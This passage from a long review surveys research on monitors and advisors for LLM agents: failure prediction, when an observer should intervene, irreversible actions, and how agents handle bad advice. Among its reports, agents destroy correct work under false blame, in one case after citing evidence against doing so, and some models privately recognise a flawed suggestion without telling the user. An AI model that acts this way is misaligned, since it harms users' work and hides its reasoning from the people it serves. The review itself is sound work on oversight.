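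Repeating runs makes the estimate of the average effect more precise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two versions of an agent requires running each version through all 500 of their tasks about 9 times, and that a 1-point difference requires 36. Wink's A/B test used a large number of real sessions for the same purpose. But neither method shows which individual runs the observer rescued or disrupted.

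### Predicting hard tasks instead of bad runs

A critic can also get a high AUROC without learning anything about the run it is scoring. AUROC compares each failed run with each successful one, and nearly all of these pairs combine runs from different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, it gives every run the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50.

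The same pattern appeared across about 80,000 coding runs. A score based only on how often the agent failed the same task in other runs reached an AUROC of 0.945. When the comparison was limited to runs of the same task by the same model, published monitors and the researchers' own predictors scored between about 0.50 and 0.55 from the first few steps. Their scores improved later in the run, when there is less left to save, and were higher for weaker agents, which developers are less likely to use.

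Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also used recorded runs to estimate how well a monitor must predict failure for early stopping to let an agent solve more tasks on the same token budget. On one set of tasks, the monitor needed a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. These thresholds don't transfer directly to advisors, which send advice instead of stopping runs. Using the budget on easier tasks first worked far better than stopping runs with the monitors the team had.

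Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, reached a similar result with seven newer models on SWE-bench Verified. Predicting failure from how often other models failed the same issue gave an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the trajectory reached about 0.62. Once they accounted for the issue's difficulty and the model's overall ability, adding the trajectory predictor made no measurable difference.

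The right response to a predicted failure depends on its cause. A retry may fix a run that failed through bad luck, but it will rarely help if the task is beyond the model. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with an agent that solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard tasks 10% of the time. A critic that detects only difficulty will flag the hard tasks, where a retry works 10% of the time, and miss the unlucky failures on easy tasks, where a retry works 90% of the time. They cite a real system, FailFast, in which restarting the runs that a predictor flagged saved tokens but raised success by only 0.2 points.

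The AUROC of 0.94 in the critic experiment came from runs of many tasks, so it too may partly reflect task difficulty. If so, the critic would tend to intervene most often on hard tasks, where recovery is least likely.

Recovery also depends on whether the agent gets information it can use. Jin and colleagues gave a small agent error messages and up to three retries. On one set of multi-step questions, this fixed 24.2% of failures that had left a visible sign, such as a malformed action, and 1.5% of those that had not. On another set, the figures were 63.5% and 1.8%, although many of those fixes only corrected the format of an answer. On spreadsheet tasks, the difference was small (21.5% against 17.4%). A warning that a run may fail gives the agent even less usable information than an error message.

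### Continuing from the same saved state

Researchers can test how an intervention affects a particular run by saving the run just before the intervention, then continuing it once with the intervention and once without it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using an agent based on Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld. The two continuations had the same environment, history and settings, and the model always chose its most probable token.

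The researchers created faults by changing what the agent saw, without changing the environment. A quarter of the way through a run, the harness replaced the current observation with one from one or two actions earlier, or with a notice that the observation was unavailable. The intervention was a "refresh", in which the harness made an extra observation of the environment and added it to the agent's context.

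In 106 tasks where the observation was two actions out of date, the refresh rescued 17 runs and disrupted 10, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +16.0). When nothing was wrong with the observation, it rescued 2 runs and disrupted 6, a net loss. The average success rate would hide many of these changes because rescues and disruptions cancel out.

Xiao and colleagues then used the paired results to train a Causal Intervention Router, which decides during a run whether to refresh. It consists of three simple statistical models. They estimate the probability that the agent has received a faulty observation, the probability p₀ that it will succeed if left alone, and the probability p₁ that it will succeed after a refresh. Their inputs include repeated actions, lack of progress, and mismatches between actions and observations. The router combines the last two estimates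 into a score:

u = (1 − p₀)p₁ − 2p₀(1 − p₁)

The first term is large when the agent is likely to fail alone and succeed with help. The second is large when the agent is likely to succeed alone and fail with help, and the factor of 2 makes the router less likely to disrupt a good run. If p₀ is 0.50 and p₁ is 0.70, u is 0.05 and a refresh looks worthwhile. If p₀ is 0.90 and p₁ is 0.92, u is −0.05, so the router leaves the agent alone even though a refresh would slightly raise the predicted chance of success. The router also refreshes only if a fault is likely and the risk of failure exceeds a minimum. It checks after one, two and four actions and refreshes at most once.

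They tested it on 75 new tasks under four conditions, which makes 300 runs.

| Observation | Never refresh | With the router | Rescued | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.33% | 81.33% | 0 | 0 |
| One action out of date | 68.00% | 69.33% | 1 | 0 |
| Two actions out of date | 60.00% | 69.33% | 9 | 2 |
| Missing | 72.00% | 73.33% | 1 | 0 |
| All | 70.33% | 73.33% | 11 | 2 |

The overall gain of 3 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 5.67. The router never intervened in the 75 runs with correct observations, but with so few runs, its true rate of unnecessary interventions could be as high as about 4%. Three quarters of the test runs had a fault, far more than an agent would normally encounter. The gain on those runs averaged 4 points, so if only 5% of runs had such faults, the overall gain would be about 0.2 points.

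It is less clear that predicting the effect of a refresh works better than detecting that something is wrong. A simpler router that refreshed about as often, but only detected faults, gained 2 points, with 6 rescues and no disruptions. The 1-point difference between the two methods has a confidence interval from −0.67 to +2.67, which includes zero.

Starting runs from the same point also doesn't show why an intervention worked. In one test, a full refresh rescued ten runs. Eight of them also succeeded when the harness made the extra observation but hid the result from the agent, so the new information wasn't necessary in those eight cases. Perhaps any small change at that point would have changed the agent's later actions, as the few different words did in the coding example.

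### Several continuations and a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) deals with this problem by continuing each run several times. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. A supervisor model reads the run before every action that can't be undone and may replace one action. The agent then continues from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its original action as a placebo. The supervisor's score is the difference between the two success rates.

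As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything. The agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen failures that tended to repeat. Without a placebo, researchers could have credited all of those successes to the observer. After subtracting the placebo's success rate, the effect was −0.6 points, which is zero within noise.

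On this test, five live supervisors raised success by 31 to 46 points on 62 runs that were going to fail, and had almost no effect on 25 that were going to succeed. The average gain was 18 to 29 points after subtracting 5 points for every intervention. These supervisors supplied a specific action, which the harness carried out, so the agent didn't have to interpret a warning.

Skill at diagnosing failures was a poor predictor of how much a model helped as a live supervisor. When GPT-6.1 Sol could read a whole failed run and knew that it had failed, its corrections raised success by 45 points. When it supervised the same runs live, it raised success by 31 points, the smallest gain among the five models. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. Three other models did about equally well at both tasks.

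The gains depend heavily on the share of runs that fail. Failures made up 71% of the test, and if they made up 20%, the best supervisor's average gain would drop from 29 points to about 8.5. That estimate assumes ordinary successful runs are as hard to disrupt as the 25 in the test. Ordinary runs are probably easier to disrupt, because Canale and Soulis kept only successes that had the same outcome in at least four of five replays. This excluded the fragile runs that an unnecessary intervention is most likely to spoil.

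## When should an observer stay silent?

An agent that makes a mistake may notice and fix it without help. In one recorded run, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem on the next step and soon reopened the airline's page to continue the search, so a warning would have been redundant. Warnings also use tokens and, as the critic experiment showed, can turn a success into a failure.

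### How often agents fix their own errors

The flight search comes from ReInBench, a dataset that Duan, Jia and colleagues built for *When to Intervene?* from 1,259 trajectories of agents doing computer-use and web tasks. The trajectories contain 1,403 errors, and the agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help.

For each error, Duan and colleagues recorded up to three points in the run. Onset is the step where the error first occurs. Recognition is the first step where the agent says that something is wrong or acts to correct it. Recovery is the first step where the record shows that the error is no longer in the way, judged by a condition written for that error. Two language models labelled the trajectories independently, and three researchers then checked every label by hand. Modgil's annotators seldom agreed on when someone should have stepped in, but whether a form field ended up with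 the right contents is a more concrete question.

The median recovery took two steps on computer-use tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48. Agents typically recognised an error within about a step, but the time they needed to correct it varied much more.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors | Fixed by the agent | Unfixed errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Computer use | 588 | 268 (45.6%) | 105 |
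| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 343 | 226 (65.9%) | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Computer use | 271 | 165 (60.9%) | 31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 66 (32.8%) | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fixed a larger share of them. The gap remained when Duan and colleagues compared only the tasks on which all three computer-use models made errors (64.4% against 43.8%). GPT-5's rate isn't comparable because its tasks and tools were different. Its recordings also lacked screenshots, so they may not show some of its recoveries.

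In 172 of the 725 recoveries (24%), the agent never showed that it knew about the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages after learning which product fits the budget, then choose that product. An observer that counts an agent as recovering only if it admits the error would miss these cases and might interrupt unnecessarily.

Agents that had fixed one error were more likely to fix later ones, but only if the errors were similar. After fixing one error, an agent fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another explanation is that some types of error, such as typing in the wrong field, are easy to fix every time. Distinguishing between these explanations would also require knowing how often agents fix an error after failing to fix an earlier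 one of the same type.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they fixed all their errors, 18.0% when they fixed some and 20.6% when they fixed none. The fact that an agent has fixed most of its errors is therefore a poor reason for an observer to stay silent about the one that remains.

### Predicting which errors need help

AdviSD's advisor learned to abstain as a by-product of learning to advise. Duan and colleagues instead built a predictor, ReCoF, whose only job is to estimate whether the agent will fix a given error. It works in four steps:

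1. Several classifiers, trained on 559 past errors, read up to five steps ending at the error. Some use the text, some the screenshots and some both. Each gives a score for how likely the error is to remain unfixed.
2. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reads the task and the same steps. Its verdict a is 1 if it expects the error to remain and 0 if it expects the agent to fix it.
3. A logistic regression combines the scores with the verdict and the identity of the agent's model.
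4. If the combined probability reaches a threshold, ReCoF predicts that the error will remain. Each agent model has its own threshold.

In the third step, the verdict also changes how much each classifier counts. Apart from scaling, the weight on classifier j is

wⱼ + (2a − 1)vⱼ

where the regression learns both wⱼ and vⱼ from past outcomes. If wⱼ is 0.5 and vⱼ is 0.3, the weight is 0.8 when the language model expects the error to remain and 0.2 when it expects a recovery.

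Duan and colleagues tested ReCoF on 238 errors from new tasks. One baseline simply prompted GLM-5.3-Flash for a prediction. Two others adapted the prompts of existing observers, Wink and *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Sentry detects a failure, it gives the agent lessons from past recoveries. The scores are Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unfixed and fixed errors. The last two columns give counts derived from the published precision, recall and accuracy. ReCoF's counts are averages over five training runs.

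| Predictor | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Unfixed errors flagged (of 94) | Fixed errors flagged (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 68.8 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 51 | 26 |
| Wink | 66.3 | 66.1 | 41.6 | 42 | 32 |
| Sentry | 61.1 | 72.9 | 50.8 | 36 | 18 |
| ReCoF | 73.5 | 74.2 | 73.0 | 65 | 30 |

ReCoF flagged 14 more of the errors that needed help than the direct prompt did, but it also raised about four more unnecessary flags. Recall rose from 54% to 69%. Precision stayed at about two thirds, so almost a third of ReCoF's flags would still interrupt an agent that was about to recover.

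Raising precision lowers recall. For Kimi K2.5, a version of ReCoF whose verdict didn't change the classifiers' weights raised precision from 71% to 87% but lowered recall from 59% to 39%. The Kimi results are the least certain because they include only 18 unfixed errors, yet they account for most of ReCoF's average gain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain of 1.3 points is smaller than the variation between training runs.

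The test also gave every predictor the step where the error occurred. A live observer would have to find the error first and would sometimes flag steps where nothing was wrong.

### What waiting costs

Suppose an observer has found an error that the agent has a 52% chance of fixing. It can interrupt at once, or wait s steps and interrupt only if the error is still there. The break-even formula for recoveries and disruptions doesn't include the cost of delay, so this example adds it. All costs are in agent steps, and the values are chosen for illustration:

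- Sending a message costs m = 1.
- Interrupting an agent that would have recovered costs a further h = 8 on average, from a 20% chance of spoiling a run worth 40 steps.
- If the agent isn't going to recover, each step of waiting costs w.

Let q be the chance of self-recovery and F(s) the share of self-recoveries complete after s steps. The expected cost is

C(s) = (1 − q)(m + ws) + q(1 − F(s))(m + h)

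The first term covers agents that need help and get it late. The second covers agents that would have recovered on their own but are interrupted first. To match the median of two steps, suppose half of the remaining self-recoveries happen in each two-step interval.

| Steps waited | Recovered by then | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 26% | 3.8 | 4.7 |
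| 4 | 39% | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 46% | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 49% | 4.6 | 8.5 |

If waiting only wastes steps (w = 1), the observer should wait about four steps. If the agent must also undo each wasted step (w = 2), waiting two steps is slightly better than interrupting at once, but waiting four is worse. The agent's chance of recovery matters as much as these penalties. With GPT-5's recovery rate of 33% and w = 2, the penalty is 3.6 for interrupting at once and 4.8 for waiting two steps.

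The example assumes that a message works just as well after the wait, which is often doubtful. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. In the median run, the error that decided the outcome came one step before the point from which the agent never recovered. Only 44% of these errors came three or more steps before that point, and the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared about ten steps after the error. Nobody tried to help these agents, so some might still have been rescued later. Even so, an observer that waits for obvious signs of trouble will often be too late.

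However, the agent also recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs, so errors alone don't distinguish the runs that fail. The agent's response is more informative. In 92% of the successful runs, it responded to an error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. Successful repairs took a median of five steps, and unsuccessful ones took 12. A reasonable rule for coding agents might therefore be for the observer to stay silent for about five steps while the agent attempts a repair, and to speak sooner if the agent has ignored an error message.

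Based on the critic experiment, *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) instead recommends against intervening in an agent's early steps. That makes sense for the question-answering runs in which the agent would have finished in a step or two. But in Zhao and colleagues' coding runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 out of 27, so a ban on early intervention would prevent the observer from helping when help was most useful.

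Drastic interventions need much stronger justification than mild ones. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated the cost of false alarms for simulated robot arms that failed in 11% to 14% of runs. Each alarm made the robot stop and start again, and this reset was assumed to cost ten times as much as a typical successful run. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have cost more than it saved if it also stopped more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor stopped 7.3% of successful runs, but would have had to stop fewer than 1.0% to save more than it cost. Replacing the reset with a short recovery manoeuvre cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor was clearly better than silence in the two main tests.

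### Actions that can't be undone

Two agents can be equally likely to fail but differ greatly in how easily they could recover. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives opening the wrong file as an example of an error that is easy to reverse. An agent that sends the wrong file to a customer can't easily undo the mistake.

Suppose the agent's next action would send the file, which is as bad as losing 200 steps, and a message from the observer would prevent half of these losses. Even if every agent that can recover does so before sending, 48% still send the file, so staying silent loses an average of 0.48 × 200, or 96 steps. Interrupting loses about 53, which is the 5.2 from before plus 48 from agents that send the file anyway. On these numbers, the observer should interrupt unless the chance of self-recovery is above about 92%. Most of the remaining loss comes from agents that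 don't act on the advice, so a guard that holds the file until someone approves sending it would do better than an advisor.

To apply this exception, the observer has to know which actions are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The previous state must have been saved in full, the agent must be able to restore it without a person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Sending a message to a customer fails the third condition once the customer has read it, even if the agent then deletes it.

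They sorted 536 tools into five classes. In their draft, 62% of the tools were in the lowest class, which covers actions that only read, and 21% were in the highest, which includes sending information to outsiders. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Asking for approval whenever an action can't be undone exactly also interrupts runs with no attack. In 1,209 such recorded runs, their guard would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

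An action can become harder to undo while the observer waits. If an agent wrongly edits a shared file, restoring the saved copy fixes the mistake, but once a colleague has edited another paragraph, restoring that copy also erases the colleague's work. Developers can make waiting safer by changing the tools and the workflow. *Revisable by Design* (2026) suggests adding functions that compensate for an action and moving irreversible steps later in the task. For example, an agent that sends its emails last has more time to find its own mistakes.

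### Who would have gained from help?

ReInBench's recorded runs show which agents recovered unaided, but not which of the others would have benefited from help, because each error has only one recorded continuation. When an agent can't fix an error alone, there may be no message from the observer that would help.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) define an intervention's advantage as the expected result of intervening minus the expected result of letting the agent continue. They measured it in ALFWorld by replaying runs to the same point and trying each option. When the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing the task to an expert was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. A high predicted risk of failure was therefore a poor guide to whether the expert could help.

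They then trained a controller on the results of these trials and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert. The controller handed over 35% of tasks, and 45% succeeded. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over more tasks (48%), but fewer succeeded (37%). The expert took over the work, however, so the gain may not apply to an observer that only gives advice.

Ji and colleagues tested advice more directly by copying 200 runs at points where Sentry had detected a failure, then continuing each one with and without its advice. Sentry itself judged that 67 agents recovered without advice and 121 with it. Of the 133 that didn't recover alone, 66 recovered with advice. Of the 67 that recovered alone, 12 (18%) failed to recover with advice. That is close to the 20% in the cost example, although some of these changes must be due to chance.

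Sentry's check on whether the agent needed help was essential. On WebShop, a small agent based on Qwen3.5-9B earned an average reward of 0.170 alone and 0.468 with Sentry. When Ji and colleagues removed the check, so that the agent received guidance at every scheduled inspection, the reward fell to 0.136, below what the agent earned alone.

Help is much more useful for some errors than for others. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that computer-use agents rarely restored an earlier state of the computer by themselves. When a separate recovery procedure gave the model the state to restore, its success rate rose more than tenfold, so the models could often undo the damage but didn't try to.

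Several of the agents in ReInBench date from 2025, and newer models may fix more of their errors without help, but they still don't fix all of them. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took long failed runs and restarted the same agent at or after its mistake, without warning it. The median error had taken 17 steps to become apparent. GPT 5.5, the best of six agents, completed at most 25.5% of these tasks within three attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 at most 7.7%. These rates can't be compared with ReInBench's 52%, because the test excluded runs in which the agent had already fixed all its errors. Averaged across the agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the mistake and 12.2% when it didn't, so a warning alone might not have rescued many of the failed runs.

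## What does a planner do with bad advice?

An observer's mistake does harm only if the planner acts on it. In recent experiments, agents often acted on bad advice, sometimes after noticing that it was wrong. They rejected it much more often when they could easily check it, for example by running a test.

In most of these experiments the bad advice came from a user or an outside advisor, so applying the results to observers is an inference. Developers train agents to follow users' instructions, so a planner might be more sceptical of an observer than of a user. It might also be less sceptical, because a harness can present an observer's message as a system reminder, as Wink's does.

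### False criticism of finished work

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to false criticism of correct work. In some of the 365 tasks in its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, the agent does the work and checks it. In others, it takes over correct work along with records that explain it. The agent then receives a message that attributes a later problem to the work but doesn't specify what to change. The records give the agent good reasons to leave the work alone, but the facts that would settle whether the work caused the problem are on systems it can't reach. The right response is to keep the work as it is and ask for more evidence.

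In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's security certificate for an error. No replacement exists, so removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway, while three other models kept it and asked the provider to check. The researchers measured the damage by replaying 60 secure connections to the site, all of which fail without the certificate.

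The table gives results for seven of the 14 models they tested in Claude Code.

| Agent's model | Accepted the blame, at least partly | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

A planner can act on unsupported criticism even after citing evidence against it. In 59% of the runs where Claude Sonnet 5 did damage, it had already cited the evidence for leaving the work alone. Qwen3.5-9B nearly always accepted the blame before doing damage. The average damage was similar whether the agent had just built and checked the work or had inherited it.

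Where the criticism appeared seems to matter more. When it was part of the project's standing instructions or records, agents accepted it and damaged the work in 39.7% of runs. This condition most resembles an observer's message that stays in the agent's context. Agents also did more damage when the criticism came from someone in authority. But each condition used different tasks, so these comparisons are rough.

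The harness also changed the results, and not in the same direction for every model. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, another coding harness. MiniMax-M3 did so in 42% of runs in Claude Code and 30% in Hermes, a third harness. A developer would therefore need to test how a planner responds to bad advice in the harness that will deliver it.

### Mistaken suggestions

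*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks from six existing benchmarks and adds a plausible but mistaken suggestion from the user, such as one that blames the wrong file for a bug. The task and its correct solution stay the same, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring the suggestion. The table gives scores without and with the suggestion on three of the benchmarks, which cover terminal tasks, coding issues and customer service.

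| Agent's model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4 → 36.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 | 88.8 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5 → 44.9 | 78.0 → 70.8 | 85.6 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4 → 53.9 | 79.8 → 71.4 | 91.4 → 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 89.2 → 79.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 89.1 → 68.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most, 46.7% of its original score on Terminal-Bench. Across all six benchmarks, 29 of the 30 scores fell. Claude Opus 4.8 usually lost the least, but the models received different suggestions on some benchmarks, so their losses aren't strictly comparable.

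Running tests partly protected agents from bad advice. In one experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Wu and colleagues told the agents to follow the mistaken suggestion in every case. The agents still solved 50% to 61% of the tasks, because they ran the tests and found that their first attempt was wrong.

When agents went along with a suggestion, they usually accepted it as fact without considering whether it was right (54% of such cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89% with GPT-5.5). In customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated user, the Gemini models' private reasoning recognised the flaw in about 92% of runs, but in 23% to 34% of those runs the models never told the user. A planner that silently disagrees with an observer could cause a similar problem, since the observer would have no reason to stop repeating the advice.

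A general warning to watch for misguided suggestions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on Terminal-Bench from 47% to 18% and eliminated Gemini 3.7 Flash's. It made almost no difference to either model on SWE-bench Verified. Naming the exact suggestion to distrust removed most of the losses, but a developer who knew which suggestion was wrong wouldn't send it.

### Helpful and misleading advisors

An agent that ignored every message would do well on both of these tests but would gain nothing from a good observer. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the same agents both helpful and misleading advice. The agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer in an online marketplace without falling for a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. The advisor, GPT-5, had the right answer in every case and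 argued for or against it.

| Agent's model | No advisor | Helpful advisor | Misleading advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | 83.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 88.3% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 100% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | 100% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 71.2% | 91.1% | 30.6% |

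Misleading advice lowered the agents' scores by about 41 points on average, twice as much as helpful advice raised them. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3 points from good advice and lost 42 to bad advice. A planner can therefore be reluctant to take advice and still be poor at telling good advice from bad. The test had only 24 tasks, so the differences between models are uncertain.

These averages give a rough idea of how reliable an observer must be. If a share g of its advice is good and the rest is bad, an agent that responds as these did will succeed more often than it would alone when

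0.911g + 0.306(1 − g) > 0.712

which requires g to be above 0.67. So about two thirds of the advice would have to be good just to break even. An observer's honest mistakes are probably less persuasive than arguments from an advisor that is trying to mislead, which would lower the threshold. But a real observer doesn't know the right answer, so its good advice would also help less.

The agents could often recognise bad advice when asked to assess it. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each recommended action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible). The average rating was 0.54 for good advice and −0.47 for bad. The problem seems to be that agents don't make this assessment unprompted, or don't act on it.

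### Reports from other agents

The setup closest to an observer and a planner is in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a senior agent reads reports from subordinates and makes the final decision. The researchers wrote the reports in advance and changed one feature at a time, across eight models and three settings.

When a lawyer in a court case misstated a fact about the earlier proceedings but the case record had it right, the agent acting as judge repeated the error in only 2.9% of rulings.

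The agents did worse when they had to weigh opinions. In decisions on conference papers, three vague reviews argued against the historical decision and one detailed review argued for it. Agents followed the vague majority in 48% of decisions, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, because the historical decision wasn't necessarily right and agents that read only the paper often disagreed with it too. But agents sided with the majority 17 percentage points more often than expected from their reading of the paper alone. The difference was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Several vague warnings could likewise outweigh one accurate report when a panel of observers advises a planner.

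Xie and colleagues also tried reminding the agents of their duties, including the duty to decide independently. This cut the rate of following the vague majority from 48% to 28%, but it also made agents somewhat less willing to accept good advice. When the majority wrote detailed reviews that supported the historical decision, agreement with the majority fell from 99% to 91%.

### Generic warnings and specific critiques

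A message can also fail because it gives the planner too little information to act on. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* tested this with a small agent that tends to invent details when a user's request is incomplete. A critic reads the agent's hidden states to look for values the user never gave, such as a made-up travel date. If it finds one, the harness blocks the tool call and returns either a generic error or one that names the invented parameter.

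The next table gives results on tasks outside the critic's training domain. Precision is the share of the agent's submitted values that were correct, and recall is the share of required values that the agent supplied correctly.

| Message | Precision | Recall | Correct calls wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 52.5% | 26.6% | – |
| Generic warning | 62.3% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| Specific critique | 66.8% | 25.3% | 13.2% |

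Both kinds of message raised precision, but at least part of the gain came from blocking bad calls, which requires no response from the agent. The 4.5-point difference between the two messages better measures the effect of the wording, and it is within the margin of error. The agent completed about 2% of whole tasks in each of the three conditions because it wasn't capable enough to finish more.

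Specific critiques have a clearer advantage on familiar tasks. When the harness blocked a call, the agent recovered 37.0% of the time after a specific critique and 23.9% after a generic warning. With specific critiques, the harness also blocked fewer correct calls (2.9% against 9.4%), and task success was slightly higher (22.1% against 20.3%, and 16.4% with no critique). Both versions used the same critic, so the difference in wrong blocks presumably comes from what the agent tried next. After a generic warning, it often guessed again or changed a different value.

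This fits the earlier finding that receipts helped mainly by listing other tools to try. Naming the missing date tells the agent what to ask the user. Generic warnings, which do not suggest a next step, lowered the success of most agents in the critic experiment.

### Safeguards for the planner

An observer could cite the step in the trajectory that supports each claim, so that the planner can look it up. None of these studies tested this with an observer. The best evidence for it comes from the court cases, where agents rarely repeated an error that they could check against the record.

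Specific details can also make a wrong message more convincing. When Xie and colleagues gave agents two detailed reviews and two vague ones, the agents leaned towards the detailed reviews, whichever decision those favoured. A citation is therefore useful only if something checks it. Ordinary code can confirm that the cited step contains the quoted text, but not that the observer's interpretation of it is correct.

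**Stating confidence.** A planner should give less weight to a guess than to a well-supported finding, but these studies didn't test whether agents use a stated probability well, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. In a third setting, Xie and colleagues had agents use witness evidence to write reports for a parliamentary inquiry. Each key claim came with two limitations, such as a small sample. When the agents cited a claim, they left out both limitations in 20% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. A planner might also drop an observer's "probably". It may be safer for the harness to act on the stated probability, for example by withholding advice below a certain confidence, though this works only if the observer is well calibrated.

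**Checking before editing** is the safeguard with the most direct support. Mao and colleagues tested three versions of it with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The simplest was a written rule against undoing verified work without new evidence that the agent could check in the workspace. The second, an irreversible-action gate, blocked destructive tool calls until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action. The third turned on the gate only when the recent transcript showed signs that the agent had accepted false blame or overlooked evidence.

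| Safeguard | Accepted the blame, at least partly | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate that responds to warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The written rule achieved most of the reduction and needs no extra software. But every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so an agent that refused to change anything would get a perfect score. The results can't show how often these safeguards would stop an agent from making a needed correction.

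Robinson and colleagues did measure this downside. Their "vigilance harness" asks the agent's model three separate questions: what action the advisor recommends, how good that action is, and what the agent would do without advice. Only the first question includes the advisor's message, so persuasive wording can't influence the other two answers.

The harness keeps a trust score, λ, which starts at 0.5. If the model rates the recommended action v, the harness uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability P that the advisor is helpful, treating (1 + v)/2 as the chance that a helpful advisor would recommend such an action. It then moves its trust part of the way towards P:

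new λ = λ + 0.5|v|(P − λ)

If the advice conflicts with the agent's own choice, the harness follows the advice only when λ exceeds the agent's estimated success rate without advice. A rating of 0.5 on the first message raises λ only to 0.56. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time without advice, the first message would need a rating of about 0.9 to change its decision.

Such a high bar blocks a lot of good advice. The harness raised success under misleading advice from 30.6% to 66.9%, but lowered it under helpful advice from 91.1% to 73.9%. Both rates with the harness are close to the 71.2% that the agents achieved with no advisor. A short written warning that the advice might be manipulative lowered success under helpful advice by a similar amount (15.6 points), but raised it under misleading advice by only half as much (18.1 points).

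On these averages, the harness is the best option only if between about 61% and 68% of the advice is good. Below that range, the agent would do better with no advisor, and above it, with the advisor but no harness. The exact limits are uncertain because there were so few tasks. The harness makes more sense for an agent that has to read messages from strangers than for one whose developer can measure the observer's accuracy and switch the observer off. Checks that produce new evidence, such as running a test, are more promising because they can confirm good advice as well as expose bad advice.

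### Letting advice expire

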